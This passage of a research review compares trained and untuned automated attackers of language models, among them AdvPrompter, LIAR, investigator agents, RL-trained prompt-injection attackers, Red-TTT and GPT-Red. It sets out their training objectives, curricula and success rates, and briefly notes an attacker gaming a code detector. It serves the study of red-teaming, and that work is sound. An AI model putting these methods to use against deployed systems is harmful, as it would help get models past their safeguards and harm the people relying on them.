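| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.227 | 0.205 | 0.238 | 0.223 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.701 | 0.758 | 0.705 | 0.661 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.231 | 0.217 | 0.249 | 0.245 |
| TinyLlama | 0.070 | 0.059 | 0.069 | 0.066 |

Each attacker scores about the same against every target. The attackers' average scores range from 0.066 to 0.706, while the averages for targets range only from 0.299 to 0.315. Taken at face value, these scores suggest that success depends almost entirely on the attacker and very little on which base model continues the text.

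Hardy and colleagues emphasise that the Mistral attacker transfers well to other targets. They suspect this is because Mistral's pretraining, unlike Llama's, lacked safety measures such as content filtering. If so, Mistral may have been prone to writing unsafe text before anyone trained it to attack, and much of the 0.7 could be due to the untuned model.

The column labels may also be swapped. The "Adversary" column would then list the targets, and the table would show that Mistral is easy to attack and TinyLlama hard, whichever model attacks them. The suspicion about content filtering would fit that reading just as well, since a target trained on unfiltered text should be easier to attack. The paper's text supports the labels as printed, and nothing in the table proves them wrong. But they are worth checking, because they imply that the choice of target makes almost no difference to an attack's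 success, which is surprising.

Running the untuned version of each attacker against each target would settle both questions. If untuned Mistral scored 0.60 against Llama, training would have added only 0.10 of the 0.701, but if it scored 0.06, training would have added 0.64. The runs would also include each model continuing harmless text by itself, which would show whether Mistral is an unusually unsafe target. The paper's only untuned control is Llama with Llama, which scored 0.062. The trained TinyLlama attacker scored 0.070 against the same target, so its training may have added almost nothing.

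### Trained and untuned writers of prompt endings

AdvPrompter attacks chat models by writing an ending for a harmful request, such as a phrase that presents the request as part of a lecture. The attacker starts as the base version of Llama 2 7B, and its training alternates between search and imitation.

In the search step, the attacker writes an ending for each training request one token at a time. At each position, it proposes 48 candidate tokens for each of the partial endings it is working on, and the program favours the four extended endings with the lowest loss

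$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_t \frac{1}{t}\log p_{\text{target}}(y_t\mid x,q,y_{<t})\;-\;\lambda\sum_t\log p_{\text{base}}(q_t\mid x,q_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the request, *q* the ending and *y* an agreeable opening that the target should produce. The 1/*t* weighting gives the most weight to the first few words of that opening. The second sum penalises endings to which an ordinary base model assigns low probability. In the imitation step, the team fine-tuned the attacker on the best endings found so far, which improves its proposals in the next round. During training, the search needs the target's output probabilities but not its gradients. Training took about 16 hours on two A100 graphics processors for a 7-billion-parameter target.

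Once trained, the attacker writes a new ending in a second or two, so it can try many quickly. To test how much of the success came from trying many endings, Paulus and colleagues also sampled endings from untuned Llama 2. Its success rate rose steadily with the number of tries too, and they concluded that variety among the endings itself helps.

Beetham and colleagues built their attack, LIAR, on the same observation. It samples endings from GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter base model from 2019, with no training and no feedback. They also tried other untuned models in its place. All the results below are for Vicuna 7B as the target, on 104 AdvBench requests:

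| Source of the ending | 1 try (%) | 10 tries (%) | 100 tries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ending added | 2.77 | 6.15 | 6.73 |
| GPT-2 | 12.55 | 53.08 | 97.12 |
| GPT-2, further trained on encyclopaedia text | 8.06 | 37.98 | 84.62 |
| GPT-2, further trained on medical papers | 19.68 | 75.58 | 99.04 |
| Llama 2 7B, base | 11.61 | 54.76 | 96.97 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | 32.91 | 40.29 | 41.35 |
| AdvPrompter | 26.92 | 84.61 | 99.04 |

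Beetham and colleagues mainly compare AdvPrompter with GPT-2, but the base Llama 2 is a better control because AdvPrompter was trained from it. Compared with that base model, training added 15 points with one try, 30 with ten and 2 with a hundred. The gain nearly disappears at a hundred tries because the untuned model has already succeeded on almost every request. Testers would therefore judge the value of training very differently depending on whether they looked only at the results for ten tries or only at those for a hundred.

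Nobody trained the two GPT-2 variants to attack, yet further training on medical papers raised the ten-try rate by 22.5 points, and further training on encyclopaedia text lowered it by 15.1. AdvPrompter's 30-point gain is only about 7.5 points larger than the gain from medical papers. Fine-tuning on almost anything changes a model's style and variety, and a control trained on irrelevant text would show how much of an attacker's gain comes from those changes alone.

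Of all these models, the chat version of Llama 2 writes the most successful endings when given one try, but with a hundred tries it does better only than adding no ending. Beetham and colleagues attribute such results to the lower variety of its endings. The choice of untuned model can therefore decide whether attack training seems to help. With one try, AdvPrompter scores 15 points higher than its own starting checkpoint but 6 points lower than the chat model.

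Sampling settings also affect the results. When Beetham and colleagues lowered GPT-2's temperature from 1 to 0.6, its ten-try success rate rose from 54.5% to 62.3%. Yet in another of their experiments, what appears to be the default setup reached only 42.4%. Differences of a few points between writers therefore mean little here.

The judge was also lenient because it only checked for refusal phrases. If an ending changes the subject so much that the target answers a harmless question, the judge still counts a success. When Paulus and colleagues rescored AdvPrompter's Vicuna 7B results using GPT-4 with a stricter guide, the ten-try success rate fell from 87.5% to 72.8%. Nobody has rescored the untuned writers' results this way. Those writers weren't trained to keep their endings relevant to the request, so their success rates might fall more.

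Even with a lenient judge, sending the plain request a hundred times, with no ending added, obtained only 6.73% of the behaviours. Adding text therefore accounts for 90 of the 97 percentage points that GPT-2's endings reached, and asking again for only about 4. On MaliciousInstruct, an easier list of requests, the plain request succeeded 26.57% of the time with one try and GPT-2's endings 25.13%. At a hundred tries, the plain request reached 43% and the endings 100%. On this list, a random ending is thus no better than none on a single try, but over many tries it helps by adding variety, as random misspellings did for Best-of-N.

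### A target that resists

On the chat version of Llama 2 7B, which has had much heavier safety training, endings from the untuned GPT-2 obtained 0.65% of behaviours with one try, 2.31% with ten and 3.85% with a hundred. AdvPrompter, the trained attacker, did little better, at 1.0% with one try and 7.7% with ten.

That comparison leaves out AdvPrompter's best version, a "warm-started" attacker. Paulus and colleagues first fine-tuned it on endings that their search had found against Vicuna 13B, then ran the usual training against Llama 2. It succeeded on 12.5% of test requests with one try and 46.1% with ten. On Vicuna 7B, by contrast, the warm start changed the ten-try rate by less than two percentage points.

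Training adds most where the untuned attacker does worst. On Llama 2, the warm-started attacker obtained 46.1% of behaviours in ten tries, while GPT-2 obtained 3.85% in a hundred. Even allowing for the different writers and the lenient judge, it's hard to see what besides training could explain that gap. The gain depends on more than one component of training, since the same method without good starting examples reached only 7.7%.

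This success also came with higher perplexity. The warm-started endings on Llama 2 averaged 158.8, compared with 86.8 without the warm start and about 12 for AdvPrompter's endings on Vicuna 7B. GCG's strings have a far higher perplexity, around 97,000, and a simple filter can catch them.

Beetham and colleagues report a perplexity of about 2 for GPT-2's endings and present this as a large advantage over AdvPrompter. The figure is hard to believe, because they also report only 2.96 for endings sampled at a temperature of 10 from the 50 most likely tokens. Sampling this way is close to picking one of the 50 tokens at random, and no model could predict such picks with a perplexity anywhere near 3. Their figures are probably on a different scale from those of Paulus and colleagues.

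### The argument from cheap tries

Beetham and colleagues compare LIAR's success in a hundred tries with other attacks' success in one. They argue that attacks should be compared by what they achieve in the time available, since an attacker needs only one success. GPT-2 writes a hundred endings in 45 seconds, including setup, while GCG takes about 16 minutes to produce a single string and AdvPrompter needs about 22 hours of training before it can produce any.

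They also offer a mathematical guarantee that best-of-*N* sampling from an untuned writer approaches the best possible trained writer:

$$\tilde\Delta\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho^*,\rho_0)}{N-1}$$

The left side is the gap between the best writer *ρ*\* and the best of *N* endings from the untuned writer *ρ*₀. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how much the two writers' probabilities differ. It is fixed for a given target and request, so the gap shrinks towards zero as *N* grows.

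The guarantee is weak, partly because it requires the untuned writer to give the best ending some probability. Otherwise KL is infinite and the bound is empty. More importantly, the proof doesn't measure the gap in success rate, or even in the attack's original reward. It replaces each ending's reward with log *F*, where *F* is the share of the untuned writer's endings that score lower. On that scale, the best of a hundred endings does well against any target, because it typically ranks near the top 1% of what the writer produces. If scores never tie, the average of log *F* for the best of *N* endings is exactly −1/*N*, whatever the target is. But an ending in the top 1% will probably still fail if 99.99% of the endings fail. This happened on Llama 2, where a hundred tries obtained under 4% of behaviours even though the bound holds as well as it does on Vicuna.

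The argument about time is stronger, but the timings cover only writing the endings, not waiting for the target to respond. Beetham and colleagues state that LIAR can generate over 10,000 endings before GCG finishes its first string. At their measured speed, writing 10,000 takes only about five and a half minutes. Getting even a 32-token answer to each would take another 32 minutes, twice as long as GCG's whole run. In GCG's 16 minutes, LIAR could write and test about 4,000 endings, which is still a lot.

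Comparing attacks at equal time makes sense when the attacker has a private copy of the target. On a commercial service that blocks accounts after a dozen refusals, a limit of ten tries is more realistic, and with ten tries AdvPrompter leads GPT-2 by 31.5 points on Vicuna 7B. AdvPrompter also needs to be trained only once, so its training matters less the more requests the attacker has.

Comparing attackers that get different numbers of tries can't show how much training added. If an untuned model with a hundred tries matches a trained one with a single try, the result shows only that extra tries can substitute for training.

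To account for AdvPrompter's training time, a tester could give the untuned writer 22 hours of extra tries. At the speeds above, that would be about 3,400 tries for each of the 104 requests. Beetham and colleagues report two sets of GPT-2 results on Llama 2, and applying Feng and colleagues' formula to them gives a success rate of 6% to 11% with that many tries. This is a very rough extrapolation from ten and a hundred tries, and the true figure could well be higher. But it would have to be several times higher to reach the warm-started attacker's 46.1%, so on this target extra tries don't look like an efficient replacement for training.

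### What each training stage adds

AdvPrompter's two versions suggest that the order and choice of training stages can matter more than whether the attacker was trained at all. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) reports results after each training stage. Its attackers, called investigators, start as Llama 3.1 8B and receive either the exact string to elicit or a description of the behaviour to elicit. The target in the main experiments is also Llama 3.1 8B.

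The supervised stage uses the fact that answering a prompt is easier than guessing the prompt behind an answer. Li and colleagues had the target answer about 110,000 real user prompts from the WildChat collection, then fine-tuned the investigator to predict each prompt from its answer. The investigator learns which kinds of prompt lead to which kinds of output, but not how to get past a refusal.

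The next stage is Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), which, like IPO, learns from pairs of winners and losers. The investigator writes several prompts for the same desired output, and in each pair the winner is the prompt that makes the target more likely to produce it. The process then repeats with the improved investigator.

DPO alone tends to settle on one trick, which for exact strings is asking the target to repeat the text. The last stage, named after the Frank–Wolfe optimisation method, therefore runs DPO again with the reward

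$$\log p_{\text{target}}(y\mid x)-\lambda\log p_{\text{earlier}}(x\mid y)$$

where *x* is the prompt and *y* the desired output. The second term penalises prompts that earlier investigators would have written, so each round has to find something new. The final attacker is a mixture of all the rounds.

For every task, the investigator wrote 25 prompts, so these are success rates with 25 tries:

| Output to obtain | Supervised stage (%) | After DPO (%) | After Frank–Wolfe (%) |
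|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviours | 42 | 98 | 98 |
| Exact harmful strings | 2.6 | 98.8 | 97.7 |
| Common misconceptions, stated as fact | 81.7 | 83.7 | 85.2 |
| Signs of a personality or mental disorder | 75.5 | 80.6 | 80.7 |

DPO added 56 points for harmful behaviours and 96 for exact strings, but only 2 and 5 points for the other two tasks. The earlier comparisons show the same pattern. Safety training makes a model refuse harmful requests, and a short string rarely appears word for word by chance, so prompts that only fit the topic rarely work. On the other two tasks, a model will readily repeat a common misconception or write in the voice of a troubled person, and an investigator trained only to write plausible prompts already succeeds about four times in five.

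Li and colleagues generated the 5,000 examples for DPO by showing a model three test-set items at a time and asking for more like them. The supervised investigator's training data did not draw on the test set in this way. Some of the 56 and 96 points may therefore come from the similarity between the DPO examples and the test items, and testing on unrelated behaviours would give a cleaner estimate.

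For the exact strings, an even simpler control is missing. If the winning trick is to ask for repetition, a person could write that instruction once and insert each string into it. That template's success rate would show how much of the 96 points could be achieved without training an attacker.

Frank–Wolfe hardly changed success rates, but it made the attacks much more varied. The entropy of the prompts, a measure of their variety, rose from 0.30 to 2.08 for harmful behaviours and from 0.11 to 3.42 for strings. For misconceptions, Li and colleagues combined the prompts from three separate rounds, and the success rate rose from about 85% to 93%. This gave them 75 tries instead of 25, so it's unclear how much of the rise came from variety.

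The results start with the supervised stage, so they don't measure what the whole pipeline added to an untuned model. This matters most for the last two tasks, where the supervised stage already scores close to the final result. The obvious control for misconceptions is to ask the target the original question 25 times. If that scored 80%, the whole pipeline would have added about 5 points. The other useful control would be a Llama given instructions but not fine-tuned. On harmful behaviours, it might beat the 42% scored by the supervised investigator, which had never practised getting past refusals.

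An attacker's size seems to matter less after training. An investigator with only 1 billion parameters succeeded on 84% of harmful behaviours and all the exact strings. Panfilov and colleagues found that general ability largely determined how well prompted attackers did, so training against a particular target may partly make up for limited general ability. One target and two attacker sizes are too few to establish this.

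Li and colleagues did test one component of the supervised stage directly. WildChat contains some jailbreaks that people wrote, and the investigator could have learned from them. They therefore repeated the training with UltraChat, a collection of machine-written instructions, and measured success on harmful behaviours against several targets:

| Target | Trained on WildChat (%) | Trained on UltraChat (%) |
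|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98 | 88 |
| GPT-4o, attack in the system prompt | 28 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, attack in the user's message | 16 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 0 |

The choice of training data made no difference on the model that the investigator trained against, since DPO could find what worked by trial and error. On GPT-4o and Claude, which the investigator had never queried in training, switching from WildChat to UltraChat cut the success rate to zero in two cases and by half in the third. The most likely explanation is that many of the attacks that transferred drew on human jailbreaks in WildChat, although the two datasets also differ in size and style. If so, much of the trained attacker's apparent skill against unfamiliar models came from imitating prompts that people had written.

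## Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

Li and colleagues' investigators did best against unfamiliar models when their training data included human-written jailbreaks. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning doesn't need such examples. It writes its own attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. What it can learn therefore depends on what the untuned model happens to write.

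### How the training loop works

*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that starts, like other attacks, with a prompt, an answer and a judge's score. The training algorithm then adjusts the attacker's weights to make high-scoring prompts more likely, and the updated attacker writes the next prompts.

Many recent attackers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. The attacker writes several prompts for the same behaviour, and the algorithm compares each prompt's score with the rest of the group:

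$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here *r_i* is the score of prompt *i*, and *r̄* and *σ_r* are the group's average score and standard deviation. Training makes prompts with a positive *A_i* more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If one prompt in a group of eight succeeds and scores 1 while the others score 0, *A_i* is 2.65 for the success and −0.38 for each failure, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all eight prompts fail or all eight succeed, no score differs from the average and the attacker learns nothing.

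Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, calculate how often a group contains both outcomes. If each of *K* prompts succeeds with probability *s*, the chance is

$$1-(1-s)^K-s^K$$

With groups of eight, this is 57% when *s* is 10%, 8% when *s* is 1%, and only 0.08% when *s* is 0.01%.

The untuned model can also limit how good the attacker eventually becomes. Some versions of the loop, including the one Yun and colleagues use, penalise the attacker for drifting away from a reference model, usually the one it started as. Under that penalty, the best possible attacker writes each prompt *x* with probability

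$$p(x)\propto p_0(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

where *p*₀(*x*) is the starting model's probability of writing *x*, *R*(*x*) is the prompt's average score and *β* is the weight of the penalty. If every prompt either always works or never does, training can multiply the attacker's odds of success by at most *e*^(1/*β*). With *β* = 0.2, this factor is about 148. It would raise a success rate of 1% to 60% but a rate of 0.01% to only 1.5%, and a rate of zero would stay at zero.

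### When every attempt fails

Yin and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a small chat model, Qwen3 4B, to write prompt injections. They tested it on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 560 injection cases, with ten attempts per case. Attackers trained directly against either of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and the more robust GPT-5.6 Terra, never succeeded. Another published method, which trains against an easy target and the hard one at the same time, also scored zero.

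They solved this with a curriculum, training the attacker against a series of increasingly robust targets. The training algorithm, the training cases and the attacker's instructions stayed the same throughout.

| Targets in training, in order | Success on Luna in ten tries (%) | Success on Terra in ten tries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model being tested | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, Luna | 1.4 | – |
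| GPT-5 nano, Luna | 87.5 | – |
| GPT-5 nano, Terra | – | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 nano, Luna, Terra | 93.8 | 45.0 |

The choice of intermediate target mattered a great deal. GPT-4o mini was easy to attack, but the attacks that worked on it almost never worked on Luna, so the attacker had almost no successes to learn from when it moved on to Luna.

Before two of the training runs against Terra, Yin and colleagues froze the attacker and tested it ten times on each of the 180 training cases. The attacker that had trained only against GPT-5 nano failed all 1,800 times. The one that had also trained against Luna succeeded on 1.9% of attempts, or about 34 times across 11 cases. That was enough for training to work, and the share of cases with at least one success in ten attempts rose from 6.1% before training against Terra to 58.3% after it. Without the Luna stage, that share reached only 2.2%.

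As Yin and colleagues point out, 1,800 failures don't prove that success was impossible. The result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about one in 600, so a much longer run might eventually have succeeded.

The control results suggest that training accounts for almost all of the attacker's success. Yin and colleagues also tested the trained attacker on six models it had never trained against. With ten tries, it succeeded in 21.8% to 95.4% of cases, depending on the model. The untuned Qwen3 4B scored 0% on five of the six models and 0.2% on the other.

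Those differences measure what training added to this model with these instructions. Qwen3 4B is small, and Panfilov and colleagues found that an attacker's general ability matters a great deal, so a stronger untuned model might well have scored above zero. The instructions may also have lowered the untuned model's score. It was told to write an authoritative, urgent message that overrides the agent's task, and Yin and colleagues' examples suggest that robust models resist this approach and that the attacker learned to abandon it during training. On one of the six models, a fixed attack text succeeded 3.6% of the time in a single try, while the untuned attacker failed with ten tries. Testing an untuned attacker with better instructions would show how much of the gain required changing the weights.

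Partial credit can also provide a training signal when successes are rare. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim et al., 2026) used a judge to score the target's answers from 0 to 1 and to score the attacker's prompts, for example on whether they stuck to the goal. An attacker can then improve before it has any clear successes, but its score can also rise without its success rate rising.

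They compared their trained attackers with the same models before attack training, given the same strategy instructions, and with several models whose refusal training had been undone. Undoing refusal training didn't automatically make a model a good attacker, so removing reluctance doesn't fully explain what attack training does.

### Collapse onto a few attacks

The basic training loop rewards only success, so once an attacker has found a reliable prompt, the loop gives it little incentive to find another. In an early example, Perez and colleagues' attacker kept producing questions about being invisible. Yun and colleagues found the same problem in methods designed to encourage variety. Their three examples from the best earlier method all reword the same question about how to find out where somebody lives.

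A common measure of variety converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculates how far apart the prompts are. Yun and colleagues found that prompts could score well on this measure while nearly all belonging to one category of harm. They therefore also used a safety classifier's labels to measure how often two prompts fell into different categories.

Their remedy is to fine-tune the target at intervals during training so that it refuses the prompts found so far, then reset the attacker to its starting weights and let it search again. The old prompts no longer earn a reward, so the attacker has to find different ones. At the end, they train a final attacker on the prompts from every round. The extra fine-tuning added about 6% to the training time.

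To compare the two methods, Yun and colleagues took a target that had learned to refuse the earlier method's prompts and attacked it with the new method's, then did the reverse. The new prompts succeeded 31.28% of the time and the old ones 0.07%. They describe this as an improvement of more than 400 times, but the difference of 31 percentage points is more informative because the old prompts' success rate is so close to zero. That difference measures how much the new method finds that the old one missed. Neither rate comes from an untuned attacker.

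Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI saw a similar collapse when they trained attackers against a single defender. Training one attacker against many defenders helped. In a test with nine frozen models, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others, which suggests the attacker had learned to look for each model's own weaknesses. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that GRPO reduced variety, and two recently proposed remedies didn't fix it.

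An attacker that has collapsed into writing the same prompt over and over gains little from extra tries, so its measured lead over a more varied untuned model may shrink as both get more tries. A success rate averaged over a fixed list of behaviours won't show this loss of variety if one trick works on all of them.

### Familiar goals and new ones

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, from a team at NVIDIA, tests whether an attacker learns a general skill or only what works on its training goals. The team trained Qwen3 8B as an attacker on 15 goals, including insults, threats and profanity. They then tested it on goals absent from training, such as making the target write malware or import software packages that don't exist.

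The control was the untuned Qwen3 8B with the same input prompts as the trained attacker. The prompts were unusually detailed, since a much larger model had supplied a specific example of each goal and a suggested way to disguise the request. Because both attackers had this help, the comparison is a good test of what training added.

| Goals | How the team scored answers | Untuned attacker (%) | Trained attacker (%) | Difference (points) | Failures converted (%) |
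|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | A language model with a list of questions | 33.89 | 85 | 51 | 77 |
| New | Automatic detectors | 20.87 | 29.35 | 8.5 | 11 |

Training added six times as many points on familiar goals as on new ones. Scores on the new goals could still have risen a lot, so a ceiling effect can't explain the difference.

But the judge changed along with the goals. For familiar goals, the team used the same kind of judge as in training, a language model answering yes-or-no questions about each response. The attacker may have learned to satisfy those questions as well as to elicit the behaviour. For new goals, the team used detectors from garak, an open-source tool for finding vulnerabilities in language models. These detectors search for text patterns and make different mistakes. When the team read the responses to malware attacks scored as failures, many contained code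 that the detector had missed.

The team changed the judge to test whether the attacker's skill would carry over to a measure it had never trained on. The change makes the 8.5-point gain more convincing, but it also makes it impossible to tell how much of the drop from 51 points comes from the unfamiliar goals. Scoring the familiar goals with garak's detectors as well would help separate the effect of the new judge from that of the new goals.

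Both attackers also scored zero on some of the new goals because the automatically written prompts had drifted from what the detector checked for, so those goals couldn't show any difference between the attackers. If this happened to a third of the goals, for example, the average gain on the others would be about 12.7 points instead of 8.5.

In earlier experiments, the team used garak's detectors directly as the reward and trained the attacker on one goal at a time. For malware, the attacker learned to make vague requests for a security script, which earned the reward because the detector only checked whether the answer contained code. The team saw little of this in the main experiment, where the attacker trained on many goals and the judge used more detailed questions.

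### Which checkpoint to report

The choice of checkpoint from a training run can matter as much as the training method. The NVIDIA team chose its main attacker by its success on held-out prompts for the familiar goals. Another of its attackers, trained against a different target, reached 37.8% on the new goals. This was 16.9 points above the untuned model, twice the main attacker's gain.

The 29.35% is still the better estimate of what a tester should expect, because a tester facing a new goal would have no results on it to justify choosing the attacker that scored 37.8%. The result does show that success on familiar goals is a poor guide to success on new ones. Similarly, three passes through the training data worked best for familiar goals, but success on some new ones peaked earlier.

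*RL-ATTACK* (2026) contains a more extreme case. Its attacker makes small edits to a text, and lower target accuracy after the attack means a stronger attack. The target's accuracy on the development data was 0.68 for all four checkpoints, but on the evaluation data it ranged from 0.02 to 0.22, so a researcher could not have used the development results to choose between them.

Picking the best checkpoint can also make training appear to help when it didn't. Suppose a run saves ten checkpoints that all have a true success rate of 30%, and a researcher tests each on 100 behaviours. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 37% on average. Training would then appear to add about 7 points over a single run of an equally good untuned attacker. Measured gains can be much smaller than that. In one *RL-ATTACK* comparison, on GPT-5.4 mini, the trained attacker's edits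 left the target's accuracy only 0.4 points lower than the untrained attacker's did (84.0% against 84.4%).

To avoid this, a researcher can choose the checkpoint using one set of behaviours and report its success on another. Repeating the training with several different random seeds would also show how much the result depends on luck.

### Training during the attack

Unlike the attackers described so far, which are fully trained before the test begins, Red-TTT, by Hu and colleagues, keeps training its attacker during the test. The attacker makes 15 rounds of eight attempts for each behaviour. After every round, the program updates a small set of added weights to favour the best attempts. It discards these weights before starting the next behaviour.

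The control for Red-TTT is the same attacker with the same 120 attempts but no weight updates. Hu and colleagues compared the two on the same 200 behaviours and four targets as in their test of PAIR and TAP. They used three attackers: plain Qwen2.5 7B, one that used a rewriting template, and Jailbreak-R1, a version of Qwen2.5 7B that other researchers had already trained to attack by reinforcement learning. On average, the frozen attackers succeeded on 55.9% of behaviours and Red-TTT on 72.4%. Updating the weights raised the success rate by 9 to 23 points in all twelve combinations of attacker and target.

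A comparison with a single attempt would have credited Red-TTT with about 64 points on average instead of 16.5.

However, Red-TTT uses more computation than its control for the same number of attempts. It scores each answer by prompting the target again to rate it, so the target may run 240 times per behaviour, and someone paying for access would be charged for every run. Red-TTT also has to update the attacker. By the approximation Beyer and colleagues used, training on a prompt takes up to about three times as much arithmetic as writing it.

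Hu and colleagues report enough data to estimate how much this matters for one pair of models. Plain Qwen2.5 7B elicited 49.0% of behaviours from Llama 3 8B with 120 frozen attempts and 66.0% with Red-TTT. The frozen attacker needed about 17 times as many attempts to reach the same 66%. Fitting Feng and colleagues' formula to the frozen attacker's two results suggests that 240 attempts would reach about 54%, so doubling the control's budget would account for roughly 5 points of Red-TTT's 17-point gain.

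Hu and colleagues report that Red-TTT succeeded on between 23% and 69% of the behaviours that the frozen attacker had missed. Both figures equal the overall gain divided by the frozen attacker's failures, which would mean that Red-TTT also succeeded on every behaviour that the frozen attacker did. That is odd, because two separate runs of a random process would usually each succeed on a few behaviours that the other missed. The team may have run Red-TTT only on the missed behaviours and added the results together, which would have given those behaviours 240 attempts in total. The paper doesn't describe doing this, and by the same estimate it would still leave most of the gain on Llama 3 8B unexplained.

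A larger concern is that Red-TTT's reward includes the score of the HarmBench classifier, which also helps decide whether an attack succeeded. When a different model judged the answers from Llama 3 8B, the gain fell from 17 points to 8.0, and a stricter scoring guide reduced it to 5.5. The gain stayed positive on all four targets in both tests.

The gain from training also seems to depend on getting many details right. When Hu and colleagues changed one setting at a time for plain Qwen2.5 7B against Llama 3 8B, the success rate fell from 66% to between 46% and 56%. With the ordinary GRPO formula, it was 50%, 1 point above the frozen attacker's 49%. All eight results with a changed setting are even whole numbers, which would be expected from a test on 50 behaviours but very unlikely from one on 200. If the team used a smaller set, each of these results could be off by several points and isn't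 quite comparable with the 66% and 49% from the full set.

### Dividing the credit between training and sampling

Hu and colleagues' results also make it possible to estimate how much Jailbreak-R1's earlier training contributed. On Llama 3 8B, the success rates were:

| Attacker | 1 try (%) | 120 tries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned Qwen2.5 7B | 7.5 | 49.0 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 6.0 | 64.5 |

The trained attacker with 120 tries scores 57 points higher than the untuned one with a single try. How much of that gain is attributed to training depends on which change is made first. If training comes first, it lowers the score by 1.5 points, and the extra tries then add 58.5. If the extra tries come first, they add 41.5 points, and training then adds 15.5. Averaged over the two orders, training adds 7 points and the extra tries add 50.

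This calculation uses the paper's data but doesn't appear in the paper. The same method gives the following results for all four targets:

| Target | Credit for training (points) | Credit for 120 tries instead of one (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.0 | 50.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.8 | 34.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 17.0 | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20.0 | 33.0 |

On every target, sampling accounts for more of the attack's success than training does, though its share varies from about five-eighths to seven-eighths. Training's share is smallest on Llama 3 8B.

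Red-TTT, which updates weights between rounds, can be added as a further component. The updates require more than one round, so it only makes sense to add them after the extra tries, which leaves three possible orders for adding the components. With Red-TTT, Jailbreak-R1 raised the result on Llama 3 8B from 7.5% to 77.0%. Averaged over the three orders, the extra tries account for 47 points of this rise, updating during the attack for 14, and the earlier training for 8 (these don't add up exactly because of rounding).

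These credits have several weaknesses:

- Jailbreak-R1 uses its own instructions, which ask it to reason about a strategy before writing the prompt. The untuned attacker received a shorter request for a single prompt. The credit for training therefore includes the effect of the different instructions.
- On Llama 3 8B, the one-try rates represent 15 successes and 12 successes out of 200. The apparent loss of 1.5 points could easily be chance, and without it training would get about 8 points instead of 7.
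- All the rates come from one judge, and the test with a different judge covered only plain Qwen2.5 7B.
- The credit for sampling applies to an increase from one try to 120. With a maximum of ten tries, sampling would get less.

The figures also don't break down the starting 7.5%, some of which may be behaviour that Llama 3 8B would have shown in response to a plain request.

Jailbreak-R1's training made little difference on a single try against Llama 3 8B but added 15.5 points over 120 tries, the opposite of what collapse would produce. One explanation is that training gave the attacker a small chance of success on many behaviours where the untuned model had practically none. By contrast, AdvPrompter's lead on Vicuna 7B had almost disappeared by 100 tries.

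### GPT-Red and the model it started from

OpenAI's GPT-Red is by far the largest of these attackers. Wallace and colleagues trained it with about as much computation as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on its recent production models. GPT-Red trained alongside varied defenders that were learning to resist it, so its targets became harder as it improved, somewhat as in Yin and colleagues' curriculum. It also started from GPT-5.5, which was much more capable than Qwen3 4B and could already write successful attacks.

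GPT-Red beat people by 84% to 13% in the comparison, which used scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition and GPT-5.1 as the target. Wallace and colleagues removed the human-written attack from each scenario and had a model write a new one.

They also ran GPT-5.5 on these scenarios. When it wrote a single attack without querying the target, it did about as well as the human attackers. When it could test attacks on the target and revise them, it did much better, and GPT-Red did better still. So part of the 71-point gap between GPT-Red and the human attackers comes from letting an untuned model test and revise its attacks. The relevant measure of what training added is the gap between GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 when it could revise its attacks, but the paper shows that GPT-5.5 rate only on a chart.

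Even that gap partly reflects GPT-Red's tendency to query the target more often. But when Wallace and colleagues compared the two models at the same number of queries, GPT-Red still had the higher success rate.

They caution that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people at red-teaming in general. People may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red never considers. The competition scenarios specified the setting and the goal in advance, so they didn't test that ability.

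The most direct test of GPT-Red's training compares GPT-Red with a frozen GPT-5.5 on ten data-theft tasks. Both attacked a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini, using the same harness, which let them work through the tasks in any order and apply what they learned from one to the next. Each attacker had three independent runs, and Wallace and colleagues plotted the number of successful injections against the number of tokens the attacker used.

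GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones. This fits the earlier results from AdvPrompter and the investigators, whose training added most where an untuned attacker did badly. The measured benefit of GPT-Red's training therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks. It would have been almost zero on a test of easy tasks and large on a test of hard ones.

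Ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate, since each is worth 10 percentage points. The three runs show how much results on these tasks vary by chance, but not how the two models would compare on ten others. The budget counts only the attacker's tokens, so the number of queries to the target may have differed.

GPT-Red also attacked a real vending machine business run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. It achieved all three of its objectives, including changing the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. Wallace and colleagues don't report testing GPT-5.5 on the same system, so the result doesn't show whether the attack needed a specially trained model.

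GPT-Red may also lead partly because it was more willing to attack, since GPT-5.5 may have held back or declined on some tasks. A version of GPT-5.5 without refusal training, like the frozen attacker in OpenAI's earlier test of repeated queries, would be a better control for measuring the skill GPT-Red gained.

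## Scoring errors that look like added value

Every gain described so far depends on a judge counting successes correctly. If the judge makes more mistakes on the attack's outputs than on the control's, the results can show a gain that doesn't exist.

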